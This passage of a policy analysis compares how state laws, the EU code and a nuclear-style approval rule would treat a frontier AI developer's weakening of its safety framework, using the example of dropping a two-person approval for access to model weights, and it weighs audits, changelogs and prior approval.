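An auditor could settle questions that outsiders can't by asking for evidence that the review took place and comparing every version of the framework. In the example, they could read the minutes from 1 March, see that the officers dropped the second approval that day, and check whether a notice appeared by 31 March. If the developer had decided that the change was immaterial, the auditor would have to judge independently whether it was.

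The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviation from the law, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. California and New York could also use the findings, because their change-notice rules are almost identical and the same notice would usually serve all three states.

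The auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules, not whether its framework is good, so a properly announced switch to one approval would pass. The report has to describe only "material" deviations, so it might not mention that a notice was a few days late. If the developer changes its framework just after one audit ends, about a year could pass before the next auditor looks at the change.

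The auditor's independence is another concern. The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient. The auditor must sign the report and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, which should help because a careless audit could damage their reputation.

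### New York's power to make rules

New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services can change the details of the system without new legislation. The New York State Assembly's text lets the office adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. The office may also consider extra reporting or publication requirements, including the filing of frameworks, if it finds that they would promote safety and transparency.

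This power seems broad enough to fix most of the gaps in the change-notice rule. The office could, for example, specify when the 30 days begin or require a marked comparison with the previous version. It could copy the EU's five-day filing rule, which would give New York a dated version with the second approval and another without it. It could probably also define "material modification", since developers can't apply the act without some definition.

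The office probably couldn't require developers to get its approval for a change. The act imposes no such duty for a rule to implement, and the office's extra power covers reporting and publication, not approval. A requirement enacted by the legislature would be safer.

The office isn't known to have proposed any rules yet, which is unsurprising because its powers take effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027. Funding should be less of a problem for it than for many regulators, because the act makes large frontier developers share its operating costs. From January 2028, it must report to the legislature every year and include any changes to the act it recommends.

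Neither New York nor Illinois accepts compliance with the EU code as a substitute for its own rules. Both allow federal standards to replace some state requirements, but neither has a similar provision for foreign standards.

### Prior approval, as at nuclear plants

The strictest rules require permission before changing a plan. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(q), applies this requirement to the emergency plans of nuclear power plants. These plans describe how a plant's operator would respond to a release of radiation, including how it would warn local officials. As with a frontier AI framework, the operator writes the plan and then has to follow it.

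An operator that wants to change its plan goes through these steps:

1. It analyzes whether the change would reduce its ability to carry out any of the functions that the plan must cover, such as warning the public.
2. If the change would not, and the plan would still meet federal standards, the operator can make the change without permission. It must keep the analysis and report the change, with a summary of the analysis, within 30 days after the change takes effect.
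3. If the change would reduce that ability, the operator must apply to amend its license. It submits the affected pages, the reason for the change, and its grounds for concluding that the weaker plan would still meet federal standards. It can't make the change until the Commission approves it.

A similar rule for AI would stop the developer in the example from dropping the second approval on 1 March. One approver is easier to fool or bribe than two, so the change would reduce the developer's ability to protect its weights from insiders. The developer would have to keep the second approval while the regulator considered its application. If it wanted to require three approvals instead, it could start immediately and report the change within 30 days.

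The nuclear rule lets the operator judge whether a change weakens the plan, much as the state laws let the developer judge whether a change is material. But an operator that decides it needs no permission has to write down why and send a summary to the regulator, which can then spot a mistaken or dishonest analysis. A developer that wrongly decides a change is immaterial under SB 53 doesn't have to tell anyone or keep a record.

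This part of the nuclear rule could work for AI even without prior approval. A state could require developers to report every change, with a short analysis of whether the change weakens a safeguard. A developer could still drop the second approval, but it would have to explain its reasoning to someone able to challenge it.

### The same change under each design

The table shows what would happen to the two-person rule under each system. The New York row is based on a hypothetical five-day filing rule, which the office has not proposed.

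| Design | Before the developer drops the second approval | Afterwards | Who can object to the weaker rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| State change-notice rule | Nothing | Publishes the new framework and a reason within 30 days, if the change is material | Nobody with power to reverse it |
| EU code | Makes sure its security still meets its goal | Adds a changelog entry and sends the AI Office a full copy by 8 March | The AI Office, after the change |
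| Illinois audit | Nothing | An auditor checks the notice, perhaps a year later | Nobody with power to reverse it |
| New York, with a filing rule | Nothing | Sends the office a copy by 8 March, besides the public notice | Nobody with power to reverse it |
| Nuclear-style approval | Applies for permission and waits | Follows the new rule only if the regulator agrees | The regulator, before the change |

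### Speed, cost and weak frameworks

Prior approval gives the best protection against a bad change, but it delays good ones. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy in less than five months of 2026, and a regulator that took three months over each loosened rule would have struggled to keep up. Some loosening is sensible, such as Anthropic's decision in 2024 to test its models less often so that staff didn't have to rush. If companies needed permission for such changes, they might keep a bad rule rather than apply.

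The delay matters less in emergencies than it might seem, because a developer that discovers a new danger normally wants to tighten its safeguards, and a nuclear-style rule would let it do so immediately. Revisions that strengthen one safeguard and weaken another are harder to handle, since the regulator may have to separate the two changes before the developer can adopt either.

Regulators also need enough qualified staff to judge the changes. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100, with higher pay and faster hiring to compete for technical talent. They had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10^25 threshold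 could soon cover hundreds of models. California has no regulator for frameworks, so the state would have to assign someone to review changes before it could require prior approval.

Changelogs and filing take far less work, because a developer already knows what it changed and why, and sending a file takes minutes. The regulator can store each version and read it closely only when something goes wrong. These rules would have made it very hard for the developer to drop the second approval secretly, though they would not have prevented the change itself.

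The most serious objection to prior approval is that it could keep weak frameworks in place. Every nuclear plant's emergency plan must meet federal standards, and the Commission approves the original plan. Nobody approves a frontier AI framework, and the state laws specify which topics it must cover but set no minimum safeguards. If California required permission to weaken a framework, a careful developer that requires two approvals would need consent to drop one, while a competitor that had never required more than one could carry on as before.

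Developers who expected to need permission to weaken their commitments would promise as little as possible in their first frameworks. They already have some reason to do this when they must announce every weakened commitment, but needing permission would give them a much stronger one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* warns that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective policies. Requiring approval for changes before setting any minimum standard would risk entrenching ineffective frameworks in the same way.

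The EU code handles this problem better because it requires signatories to keep their frameworks state-of-the-art, instead of treating a company's existing framework as the standard. The glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a weak framework must improve even if the company never edits it. But the term is vague enough that two experts could easily disagree about whether it requires a second approval, and a small regulator may hesitate to challenge a large company over it.

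It makes sense for states to start with rules that are easy to follow, such as requiring a public changelog for every edit and a copy for the regulator within five business days. These would be useful even while frameworks remain uneven. Prior approval makes sense only once a state has set minimum standards, and then only for a few safeguards whose failure would be hard to reverse. Protection of model weights is a good candidate, because a company can't recall stolen weights. The change could go ahead if the regulator didn't object within ten business days, so that a shortage of staff wouldn't block every revision.

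### What reformers proposed in 2026

None of the year's best-known reform proposals appears to deal directly with changes to frameworks. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major laboratory to ask California to amend SB 53. In August it proposed covering models still in training or evaluation, requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthening cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident focuses on conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, as happened at Hugging Face.

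These reforms would add to developers' duties without changing how they can revise their frameworks. But if the law itself required strong security for unreleased models, the developer in the example might breach that requirement by dropping its second approval, even if it published the change promptly.

California's November recommendations for state-set baseline standards and independent testing could make a bigger difference. The proposals in the Governor of California's summary would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The summary contains no rule on notice, changelogs or approval for framework changes.

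Baseline standards would still limit how far a developer could loosen its framework. If the state required two people to approve access to the weights of the most capable models, a developer could not change its framework to require only one. Baseline standards would also supply the minimum that a nuclear-style approval rule needs. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A bill that sets baselines could easily include a changelog and a filing deadline as well.

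The main frontier AI proposals in Congress focus on evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Those powers wouldn't depend on how a developer edits its framework. None of the proposals is law, and none would override stronger state laws, so the states' change-notice rules would probably survive if one passed.
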